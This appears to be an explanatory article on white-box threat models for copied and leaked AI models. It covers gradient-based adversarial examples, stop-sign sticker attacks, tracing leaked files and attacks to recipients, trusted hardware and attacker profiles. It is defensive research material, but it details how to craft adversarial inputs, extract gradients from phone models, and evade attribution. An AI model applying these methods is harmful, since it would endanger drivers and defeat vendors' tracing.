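# White-box threat models for leaked and copied AI models: what attackers want, what defenders can trace, and when the assumption is justified

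## Models, copies and the parts of a threat model

A trained AI model is, in practice, a file containing a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the file and software that can read it can run the model, take it apart and pass it on. A vendor may put the same model in every car of a product line, or send it to every customer who wants to run it on their own servers. A white-box threat model describes an attacker who can read one of these files, unlike an outsider who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Researchers use such threat models to work out what a dishonest recipient could do to their own copy and to everyone else's, and what the vendor could later establish about the source of an attack or a leaked file.

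### Weights, architecture and gradients

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training sets them: a computer runs the model on many examples with known answers and keeps adjusting the weights so that the outputs move closer to those answers. The architecture is the plan of the calculation that the weights enter into. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, write the calculation of a neural network as a chain,

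$$f(x) = f^{(k)}(\cdots f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x))),$$

where $x$ is the input and $f^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th layer, a step that takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using its own weights, and hands on the result. In an image classifier, $x$ is the brightness of every pixel, and the last layer gives a score for each class: stop sign, yield sign, speed limit. Weights without an architecture are a long list of numbers with no instructions. Someone who has both can compute everything the model computes, and can also compute its gradient.

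A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed. Each slope gives how fast some result rises or falls when that number goes up a little. Training uses the slopes for the weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* that an attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the slopes for the input, and uses them to change the input.

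A toy example shows why this is so useful. Suppose a classifier takes only four pixels, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It computes the score $3a - 2b + c - 4d$ and outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. An image with brightnesses 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.5, so it is classified as a stop sign. The gradient is the four weights, 3, −2, 1 and −4. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 therefore darkens $a$ and $c$, where the slope is positive, and brightens $b$ and $d$, where it is negative. Together these changes lower the score by $0.1 \times (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 1.0$, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign". Only three of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.1 push the score below zero, so someone guessing without the weights would usually fail.

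The advantage of knowing the weights over guessing grows much larger with more pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out the general case for this simple kind of model. If there are $n$ pixels, the weights have average size $m$, and each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction its weight indicates, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift, even though each pixel changes by the same amount as before. Random noise has no such effect, because the increases and decreases in the score cancel on average. They tested this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

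Deep networks are not simple sums, so their slopes differ from one image to the next and hold only in its neighbourhood. The recipe carries over anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues compute

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $J$ measures how wrong the model is, and $\nabla_x$ stands for the slopes with respect to the input. The $\theta$ in the formula is the weights, which is why an attacker would like to have them. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the classification of a photograph. A change that size corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and people don't see it.

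The altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For images, Yuan and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the smallest change to $x$ that moves the model from the right label to a different one. A forbidden output need not involve misclassification. For example, a chatbot may produce text that its vendor trained it to refuse.

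### A traffic-sign classifier with 1,000 recipients

A vendor might train a traffic-sign classifier and ship it to 1,000 recipients, one of them malicious, who each run it in a car. This set-up comes from Zhang and colleagues, who describe one of a seller's many buyers experimenting on the classifier in their own car, altering a road sign, and waiting for a victim to drive past. Finding an alteration that works might take some 10,000 trials, each of which means feeding something to the car's sensors and watching the result. The attacker can run these trials at home on their own car, but would find it hard to run them on the victim's.

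Their malicious buyer can only query the classifier, because they assume special hardware hides the weights. The malicious recipient in the example here can read the weights of one copy.

If all 1,000 copies are identical, an input that fools one fools them all, because the same weights give the same output for the same input. But two cars on the road never see quite the same input. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to account for this variation. The researchers photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, added artificial crops and brightness changes, and used the gradient to search for one pattern that would fool the classifier across the whole collection. A mask kept the pattern on the surface of the sign and made it look like graffiti, and a penalty steered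 the search away from colours that a printer cannot reproduce. On a real stop sign, the resulting black and white stickers made the classifier give the wrong reading that the researchers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The researchers knew all the classifier's weights, as the malicious recipient does, but they had built the classifier themselves, so the results are weak evidence about any car on sale.

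The malicious recipient can also post the file online, which takes no stickers or skill with gradients. Anyone who downloads it can then use the classifier without paying and search it for weaknesses in the same way, so the vendor faces an unknown number of white-box attackers instead of one.

### Tracing an attack and tracing a file

Suppose the police take down an altered stop sign. The investigator has an input and wants to know which copy of the model the attacker used to build it. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, using only the adversarial examples that an attacker left behind. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also start from adversarial examples and a few candidate copies in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, and look for the most likely source.

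Now suppose the vendor finds its classifier on a file-sharing site. The investigator has the weights but no attack, and must work out which recipient the file came from.

The vendor can't answer either question if all 1,000 copies are identical, because the evidence fits each of them equally well. It has to make the copies differ before shipping them. To trace a leaked file, the vendor needs a difference that it can still detect after the leaker has tried to remove it. To trace an attack, it needs a difference that affects which alterations work, so that a sticker pattern made with copy 412 carries some sign of that copy. In *Sitatapatra* (2019), researchers built different secret settings into different models and found incidentally that they could often match an adversarial example to the model used to make it. They compared this to "traitor tracing" in cryptography, where a distributor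 works out which customer's key has leaked.

The two kinds of tracing can also mislead in the same way, because both identify a copy, and identifying the culprit takes other evidence. If recipient 412 posts the file and a stranger downloads it and makes the stickers, tracing the attack leads to copy 412, even though recipient 412 didn't tamper with any signs. If a thief took the file from recipient 412's garage, tracing the file leads to recipient 412, who at worst left a door unlocked.

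A vendor can put an ownership watermark into every copy of a model to recognise the model as its own later, or a recipient fingerprint into only one copy to identify who received it. Papers often use "fingerprint" instead for a trait that a model has without anyone adding it, which is how the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) distinguishes fingerprints from watermarks. "Natural fingerprint" is a less ambiguous name for such a trait. One common kind consists of inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where two independently trained models are likely to disagree, as *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) explains.

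In *IrisFP* (2026), the owner keeps a secret set of test inputs, sends them to a suspect model, and counts how many answers agree with those of the original. Enough matches show that the suspect derives from the owner's model. For the vendor of the traffic-sign classifier, this test would identify the model but not which of the 1,000 recipients leaked their copy.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

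*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as specifying the conditions under which a defence should be secure and exactly what security the defence promises. A threat model normally has three parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The current standard taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same three. It also sorts attacks by the type of AI system and by the stage of its life at which the attack happens. The altered sign is an attack on a classifier that is already in use.

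The goal is what the attacker wants to happen, and it has to be fairly specific. Making a car misread a stop sign as anything else is easier than making the car read it as "speed limit 45". Carlini and colleagues point out that some errors may not interest anyone, such as a malware detector flagging a harmless program.

Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system, and it depends largely on access. White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and architecture, and so to compute its gradients. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. The lowest level in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) is no-box access, which means no access to the target at all, not even through queries. Definitions of white-box access vary. In the general definition given by Vassilev and colleagues, the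 attacker also knows the training data, but their account of white-box attacks on classifiers requires only the architecture and weights.

Capability is what the attacker can change. The malicious recipient can put stickers on a sign, which the NIST scheme classes as control over a deployed model's input data. Rewriting the weights in somebody else's car would be a far greater capability, whereas reading the weights of one's own copy is knowledge. Without limits on capability, no defence could succeed, because an attacker who can do anything could replace the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign. Researchers usually limit capability by capping the size of the change, written $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$.

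The claim "our classifier resists altered signs" cannot be tested without a threat model. A failed attack might have succeeded if the attacker had had the weights, and the vendor can dismiss a successful attack as one it never meant to cover. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that a proposed defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to falsify.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models. The researchers did not have the cars' weights, so they built the attacks on publicly available models, hoping they would also work on the cars. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for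 attacks transferred between academic models. But an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

Knowing the weights may account for some of the difference between the 6.67% and the 84.8% from the stop-sign experiment, but the target also changed, from a bare classifier to a whole car, and so did the meaning of success. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly memorise a sign once they have detected it, and keep it until the car has passed. To hide a sign, the attacker must therefore fool the system at every moment when it could detect the sign, whereas making a fake sign appear takes only one moment. If an attack worked half the time at each of ten independent moments, hiding would succeed about once in a thousand approaches ($0.5^{10}$), and a fake sign would fail to appear equally rarely. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks to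 account for this memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, accordingly warns against comparing success rates across threat models or objectives.

A testable version of the vendor's claim would have to be much longer. One possible version is that an attacker who can read all the weights of one copy and cover up to a tenth of a stop sign with stickers cannot make another recipient's car miss the sign on more than 1% of approaches.

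## What white-box access to a deployed model includes

The malicious recipient in the traffic-sign example has one file containing the architecture and weights of one copy of the classifier. They can use it to compute gradients and the outputs of the intermediate layers, called internal activations, which the car never displays. They can also fine-tune the copy by training it further on their own data.

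The file doesn't include the vendor's training images or training settings (hyperparameters) such as the learning rate. It also doesn't include any defence that runs outside the model, such as a filter on the camera image, or any secret random number (seed) the vendor used to make this copy differ from the others. Papers make different assumptions about how much of this a white-box attacker knows, and some don't specify them.

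### Training data and queries

Yuan and colleagues include the training data and hyperparameters in white-box access. So does *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This is an odd choice, because an attacker who has the whole training set already knows which records are in it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists architecture, parameters and gradients and ends with "etc.", which leaves it unclear whether the data is included. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the boundary most clearly. It counts weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, and puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access.

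Because of these differences, the same attacker can have different labels. A grey-box attacker is anyone between black-box and white-box, and NIST (2025) gives the example of someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. The malicious recipient fits that example but would be white-box under NIST's narrower definition for classifiers.

Lacking the training data matters little to an attacker building adversarial examples, because the gradient is calculated from the weights, the input and the right answer, without the training set. *BUZz* (2019), a paper on defending image classifiers, also treats the training data as less informative than the weights.

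*BUZz* also points out that attacks called "white-box" usually use only the gradients, even though someone with all the weights can also query the model as often as they like. This matters when a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking. An attacker can then estimate usable gradients by querying the model and watching how its answers change. A defence tested only against gradient attacks may therefore still fail against someone who has the weights.

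*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what an attacker might know instead of using labels such as "white-box", because earlier researchers had used them for slightly different assumptions. The list covers the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any randomness used when the model runs. If the weights are secret, it also covers whether the attacker can send queries, and whether the answers contain full scores or only the top label.

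The label "white-box" is still useful in its narrow sense, which covers only the architecture, the weights and whatever an attacker can compute from them. A threat model has to state separately whether the attacker knows the training data, the defence and any secret key.

### The defence and its secrets

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A defender may keep a small secret if they can replace it efficiently after a leak and nobody can extract it through queries. Adding one fixed random vector to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

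*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also counts the defence as part of white-box knowledge. An attacker who knows the model and its training data but not the defence is grey-box in that survey.

Usage splits over the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that transforms each image with a secret key before the model sees it, and calls an attacker white-box even if they lack the key. The vendor can replace that key only by retraining the model, which is hardly an easy replacement. Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, call an attacker with the weights but not the secrets grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for someone who has both. Their secrets are small changes to the input together with the responses they trained the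 model to give. (They call these "fingerprints", but they have nothing to do with identifying recipients.)

The meaning given to "white-box" affects what a reader would conclude about the detector. It scored 98–100% against attackers without the secrets, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The researchers then designed an attack for someone who had the secrets, and it fooled the detector but took a lot of computation. They could have called the detector robust to white-box attacks under the 2020 usage, but not under their own.

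Attackers may also discover what the defender keeps secret. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports recovering one secret component of a defence from queries alone, on all 100 models tested. If a defence uses several keys, only some may leak, so *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports accuracy under attack by the number of keys the attacker knows. An ensemble of four sub-models stayed accurate when the attacker knew one key, whereas one leaked key defeated earlier models that had only one.

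When a vendor makes each copy different, the secret is the seed behind each copy. Zhang and colleagues allow their malicious buyer to know the algorithm that generates the copies, but not the seeds or the training data. The vendor can even delete the seeds once the copies exist. In one of their designs, copy $i$ computes

$$M_i(x) = \frac{M(x) + R_i(x)}{\lVert M(x) + R_i(x) \rVert_1},$$

where $M$ is the original classifier, $R_i$ is an extra component generated from seed $i$, and the division only rescales the scores.

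The buyer can't read the weights, and this design depends on that. A recipient who could open the file would find $M$ and $R_i$ side by side. They could delete $R_i$ and keep $M$, the original classifier, which is also in every other copy. Deleting the seed wouldn't prevent this, because $R_i$ already contains what the seed produced. The recipient still wouldn't know the extra component in the victim's copy.

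### White-box access to which model?

An attacker might be able to read their own copy of the model, the victim's copy, or a model from which both descend. If both devices run the same version, reading one's own copy is as good as reading the victim's. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats opening one device as white-box access to every device that runs the same model.

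"Identical" here means identical in what the copies compute, and the numbers in the files may still differ. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a November 2026 paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, describe how this can happen. Suppose one neuron multiplies its input by 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the result to a layer that multiplies it by 3. Changing the 2 to 20 and the 3 to 0.3 leaves every output as it was. For a whole layer $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ followed by $z = Vh + c$, where ReLU is the step that replaces negatives with zero, the vendor can substitute

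$$W' = DPW, \qquad b' = DPb, \qquad V' = VP^{\mathsf T}D^{-1}.$$

Here $P$ reorders the neurons and $D$ multiplies each by a positive number. The next layer undoes both changes, so the model's outputs and its gradients with respect to the input stay the same, apart from rounding errors. A sticker pattern that fools one such copy therefore fools them all, even though the vendor could tell 1,000 of these files apart.

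If the copies compute different functions, reading one does not give an attacker white-box access to the others, and it may not reveal the original from which the vendor made them. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two attackers. The "weak attacker" can read a copy on a compromised device but knows nothing about the original model. The "strong attacker" has full knowledge of the original's decision boundaries, perhaps from collecting many copies and inferring what they have in common. In the tests in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, attacks built on the original succeeded against individualised copies 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for attacks built on another copy.

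That paper also describes attacks from one device on another as occurring in both a "white-box condition" and "black-box settings". Both descriptions can be right, because the attacker has white-box access to their own copy and much less access to the victim's. A threat model that uses only one of these labels leaves out the attacker's access to one of the two copies.

### Parents and surrogates

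Many companies fine-tune an openly released language model on private data and deploy the result. Anyone can download the parent model, but only the company has the fine-tuned weights. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who has the parent's weights, $\theta$, and knows that the private model was fine-tuned from the parent. The private model's weights are $\theta + \Delta$, and the attacker doesn't know $\Delta$, the fine-tuning data or the training procedure. The attacker also can't query the private model.

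Tan and colleagues describe this as white-box access to the parent and no-box access to the target. They classify earlier jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its vendor trained it to refuse) the same way, listing access to the target separately from access to the model on which the attacker built the prompt. Separating the two avoids most of the confusion. Prompts built on a target's own parent also worked better than prompts built on unrelated models, so access to the parent helps, but it isn't white-box access to the private target. An attacker can normally also query a public chatbot, so the no-box assumption describes a weaker attacker than many real ones.

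An attacker who can only query a target classifier can train their own model, called a surrogate, to imitate its answers. They then have white-box access to the surrogate and can compute its gradients, but they still have only black-box access to the target. A surrogate that agreed with the target on every possible input would have the same gradients, like the rescaled copies above. Agreement on the inputs the attacker queried doesn't guarantee matching gradients.

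### Weights without gradients, and gradients without weights

Phone models are a hard case for the definition, because a phone can run a model without offering any way to compute its gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, collected 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022 and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. The software for this format has no function that returns gradients or activations, so earlier researchers had attacked such models indirectly, through surrogates, even though the files contained the architecture and weights.

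Zhou and colleagues tried to convert the models to PyTorch, a framework that does compute gradients. Existing tools converted only 16 of the 244. One common obstacle was that phone models often store a weight as an 8-bit whole number $q$ and recover a usable value as $(q - q_0) \times s$, where $q_0$ and $s$ are constants in the file. The converters kept this calculation as a separate operation inside the model, where PyTorch couldn't handle it. The researchers did the arithmetic in advance and saved the results as ordinary weights. They also replaced phone-specific operations with equivalents. When they had to guess at an equivalent, they accepted it only if its outputs stayed close to the original's on 100 random inputs. With these repairs, 226 models converted. The other 18 contained custom or outdated operations that the tool couldn't match.

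They then attacked nine image classifiers by building adversarial examples on the converted versions and testing them on the phone models. For comparison, they built other examples on surrogates, which were similar public models that they fine-tuned. With the largest changes they allowed, the examples from converted models produced a wrong label for 96–100% of images, and those from surrogates for 2–41%. The paper's headline result, a rise in success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%, comes from one classifier and uses changes a hundred times smaller. With changes that small, the success rate was below 3% for four of the others.

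These apps are several years old, so the 92.6% conversion rate may not hold for current formats. The study still shows that a recipient who can read the weights has white-box access even if the software supplied with the model won't compute gradients, because they can compute them with other software.

Some operations have no useful gradient, whatever software is used. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a workaround in which the attacker runs the real operation to compute the output but substitutes a smoother one to compute the gradient. Against a defence that compressed images as JPEGs, the researchers calculated the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. With this and two other techniques, they circumvented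 seven of the nine defences they studied.

Someone can also have white-box access without being able to copy the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on a model through an interface that prevents copying. A dishonest auditor could use the gradients to design stickers for a stop sign, just as the malicious recipient can, but could not post the file online. The vendor might therefore have to trace an attack, but not a leaked file from this source.

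### Models inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a region of a chip that the rest of the device, including its operating system, can't read or modify. If the classifier stays inside this region, the recipient can only send it inputs and see its outputs, so they have black-box access to their copy even though they have the car it runs in.

Encrypting the file doesn't achieve this by itself. Oesch and colleagues point out that a device can keep a model encrypted in storage and still expose its weights while running it. Secure regions on small devices tend to have little memory, so most designs put only some of the layers inside, and an attacker may be able to read the rest. One design, Slalom, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary processor, which has access to the weights. If the vendor started from an openly released parent model, the attacker can exploit that as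 well. Saying that a model "runs in a trusted execution environment" therefore doesn't establish what the recipient can read unless the vendor also says which layers are inside and whether the parent model is public.

The region can also fail. CLKSCREW broke Arm's TrustZone and Plundervolt broke Intel's SGX, both by misusing the processor's own power-management controls to cause errors. Oesch and colleagues treat these as historical results about specific implementations, but use them to argue against assuming that such a region will withstand an attacker who has the device.

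A defender can also lock the model to its hardware, so that it works correctly only with a secret key held by the device. A recipient might copy the locked file, recover weights that work elsewhere, or keep querying the device, and preventing one of these doesn't prevent the others. Researchers later recovered information about one locking scheme's key from the locked weights and the device's answers to queries, without reading the key itself. Someone with only the locked file doesn't have white-box access to the working model, because they can read the file's numbers but can't yet compute what the model computes.

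### Four attacker profiles

The same person may thus have white-box access to the model on one device and black-box access to the model on another, depending on how each device protects it. Oesch and colleagues start from what the attacker can do to the device, and define four profiles:

- Query access (A1): the attacker chooses inputs, including what a sensor sees, and observes the outputs that the device normally provides.
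- Software control (A2): the attacker controls an app, driver or operating system outside the protected region.
- Device capture (A3): the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or radio emissions, and attempt limited fault injection, which means disturbing the chip so that it makes errors.
- Laboratory access (A4): the attacker can also open the chip's packaging and probe its circuits.

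None of these profiles specifies whether the attacker has the weights. Someone who controls the software on an ordinary phone can often copy a model from its memory, but if the model ran inside a working trusted execution environment, the same person could only query it. It also matters whose device the attacker controls. An attacker who takes over the software in the victim's car may be able to read the victim's copy directly, and giving each device a different copy won't prevent that.

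The profiles run roughly from less access to more, but each one doesn't necessarily include the access in those before it. An attacker can trigger some faults through software without touching the device, and holding the device doesn't necessarily give someone control of its protected region. A vendor who shows that a car withstands a thief with measuring equipment therefore hasn't shown that it withstands malicious software.

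Oesch and colleagues also want security claims to state the attacker's budget: how many queries or physical measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. Queries need separate limits for each copy. In their 2021 work on distributing different copies, Zhang and colleagues treat about a million queries to the attacker's own copy as feasible, but allow only one or a few attempts on the victim's. Attacks that measure power use or radio emissions typically average many readings of the same calculation, so a device whose weights stay secret after a thousand readings might leak them after a million.

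The number of captured devices matters most when the copies differ, because each extra copy may reveal more about the original or about how the copies vary. Oesch and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as attackers capture more devices, and ask researchers to report results for each number of captured devices.

Limits on the attacker's time are more contentious. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against artificial limits on an attacker's computation, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. A model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. A threat model can still state a time budget if the limit comes from the attacker's situation. For example, someone who has to return a borrowed car by Monday has only the weekend to get the weights out, but once they have a copy, they can compute gradients at home for months.

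## What attackers want and what defenders want in return

The recipient of copy 412 could use the file to fool their own car or somebody else's, sell the classifier under another name, escape blame for any of this, or shift the blame to recipient 230. An experiment that measures success at one of these goals may reveal little about the others. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objected that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. To avoid this, a threat model has to specify the attacker's goal and what counts as reaching it.

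### Fooling one known model

The simplest goal is to get a wrong output from a model that the attacker can study. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) distinguishes untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class will do, from targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class. *FedRight* (2023), a paper on protecting the ownership of jointly trained models, gives a condition for each, which amount to

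$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{(untargeted)}, \qquad f(x') = t \quad \text{(targeted)},$$

where $x'$ is the altered input, $y$ is the right class and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker has chosen. In both cases $x'$ must stay within the permitted distance of the original.

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted success rate for the same inputs can't be lower than the targeted rate. The German traffic-sign collection that Zhang and colleagues used to test distributing different copies of a model has 43 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds with any of 42 wrong answers, and a targeted attack with only one. The distinction matters on the road because a car that reads a stop sign as "yield" will probably still slow down, but one that reads it as "speed limit 45" may not.

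### Fooling other people's copies

If the copies differ, fooling one's own is only a step towards fooling someone else's. Zhang and colleagues define success entirely in terms of the victim's copy:

$$\arg\max M_{\text{vic}}(x) \neq \arg\max M_{\text{vic}}(x').$$

Here $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score, so the attack succeeds if the victim's copy classifies the altered sign differently from the original. A targeted attacker needs $\arg\max M_{\text{vic}}(x') = t$ instead.

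The attacker can try a sign at home and throw it away if it fails, so the useful number is the chance that a sign works on the victim's copy given that it worked on the attacker's. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, write this as

$$\Pr(C_{\text{vic}} > \tau \mid C_{\text{atk}} > \tau),$$

where $C$ is the effectiveness of an attack against a given copy and $\tau$ is the level at which it succeeds. If the attacker has several copies and keeps only the signs that fool all of them, the condition after the bar covers all of those copies.

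In experiments, researchers estimate this probability as $|B \cap C| / |B|$, where $B$ is the set of altered images that fool the attacker's copy and $C$ is the set that fool the victim's. In one test by Zhang and colleagues on traffic signs, an attack fooled the attacker's own copy 96.4% of the time, but only 0.5% of the successful images also fooled another copy. The attack's measured success therefore depends heavily on which copy is tested.

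An attack with a 0.5% chance of fooling any one car can still be dangerous, because an altered sign at a junction can affect every car that passes. If each of the other 999 cars had an independent 0.5% chance of misreading the sign, the attacker could expect about five to do so, and the chance of at least one would be 99.3%. The attack would nearly always fail against a particular person, but that wouldn't matter to an attacker who doesn't care whose car it is and would nearly always succeed.

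For an attacker of the second kind, a better measure is the share of all copies that a sign fools. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, define it for a targeted attack as

$$\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x; t) = \Pr_{M \in \mathcal{M}}[M(x) = t],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of models and $x$ is the input shown to them. They use the formula to recognise stolen models, but it applies equally well to a fleet of cars.

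An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts on a single victim. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. At 0.5% per attempt, ten attempts give a 4.9% chance, and it takes about 140 to reach 50%. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. An unchanging copy gives the same answer every time it is shown the same image, so the attacker needs a new sign or different viewing conditions.

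Repetition helps more against a defence that behaves randomly. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang and colleagues tested a network with random layers that blocked at most 5.19% of attacks built on another device. The blocking rate fell to 1.23% when the attacker had five attempts and 0.78% with ten. If the attempts had been independent, all five would have failed less than one time in a million, so attacks on a few images must have failed repeatedly.

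### Three signs, four copies

Suppose the recipient of copy 412 wants cars to read stop signs as "speed limit 45" and alters three signs, one with dots, one with stripes and one with blocks. A researcher shows each sign to four copies of the model, all of which read an ordinary stop sign correctly. Copy 17 is in the intended victim's car.

| Sign | Copy 412 (attacker's) | Copy 17 (victim's) | Copy 230 | Copy 655 |
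|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Speed limit 45 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Stripes | Speed limit 45 | Yield | Stop | Stop |
| Blocks | Speed limit 45 | Speed limit 45 | Yield | Yield |

To score attribution, suppose also that an investigator finds a sign, knows only which of the four copies it fools, and accuses one of their recipients at random. The same twelve readings then give very different results depending on the goal:

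| Attacker's goal | Dots | Stripes | Blocks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool own copy, targeted or untargeted | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Fool the victim's copy, untargeted | No | Yes | Yes | 67% |
| Fool the victim's copy, targeted | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Fool other copies, untargeted | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 44% |
| Fool other copies, targeted | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 11% |
| Fool every other copy, targeted | No | No | No | 0% |
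| Avoid being accused | 0% | 50% | 75% | 42% |
| Get an innocent recipient accused | 0% | 50% | 75% | 42% |
| Use or resell the model | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | – |

A paper about the attack could report 100% success and a paper about a defence could report 0%, and both could give every reading accurately. The score also depends on the number of attempts. If the attacker shows the victim one sign chosen at random, the untargeted attack works two times in three. With two different signs it always works, because only the dots fail.

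The two rows about accusation match only because this investigator always accuses someone. If the investigator accused someone only when a sign fooled exactly one copy, the attacker would avoid blame with the stripes and the blocks, but the investigator would not accuse anyone innocent. Actual tracing methods use more detailed evidence than which copies a sign fools, such as the scores inside each copy.

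### Using or reselling a stolen model

A thief who wants the classifier for their own use needs no altered signs. They succeed as soon as the file runs and gives good answers. Selling access to it is harder, because the vendor may become a customer and test it. Lukas and colleagues therefore give the thief a goal with two parts, which can be written as

$$\mathrm{acc}(\hat{M}) \geq a \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Verify}(\hat{M}) = 0.$$

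Here $\hat{M}$ is the thief's model, $a$ is the lowest accuracy the thief will accept, and $\mathrm{Verify}$ is 1 if the defender's test identifies the model as stolen. In the experiments on a set of small photographs, $a$ was 85.55%. Without an accuracy requirement, the goal would be trivial because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the model.

They also assume that the thief can't get correct labels for all the training data, because otherwise the thief would not need to steal the model. This assumption is reasonable for medical images, which need experts to label them. It is weaker for a model whose main cost is computation, since a thief might have plenty of data but be unable to afford the training.

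*VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) separates outsiders, who imitate a model by querying it, from insiders, who have its weights. Insiders try to escape detection by fine-tuning the model or pruning it (deleting parts that contribute little). The recipient of copy 412 is an insider in this sense.

### Avoiding blame and shifting it

Let $\mathrm{Trace}(e)$ be the recipient whom an investigator names after examining evidence $e$, which may be a sign or a leaked file. Recipient $i$ avoids attribution if

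$$\mathrm{Trace}(e) \neq i,$$

which includes the case in which the investigator names nobody. To get a particular innocent recipient $j$ blamed, the attacker needs $\mathrm{Trace}(e) = j$. This is harder in the same way that a targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one.

An attacker can often tamper with the evidence before anyone examines it. *TRACE* (2026) considers a reseller who licenses an AI agent and passes it off as their own. The agent's developer wants to recognise it from records of its actions, but the reseller stores those records and can edit them before a verifier sees them, without needing the weights. Likewise, the recipient of copy 412 can fine-tune the classifier before posting it, or take down an altered sign after the attack.

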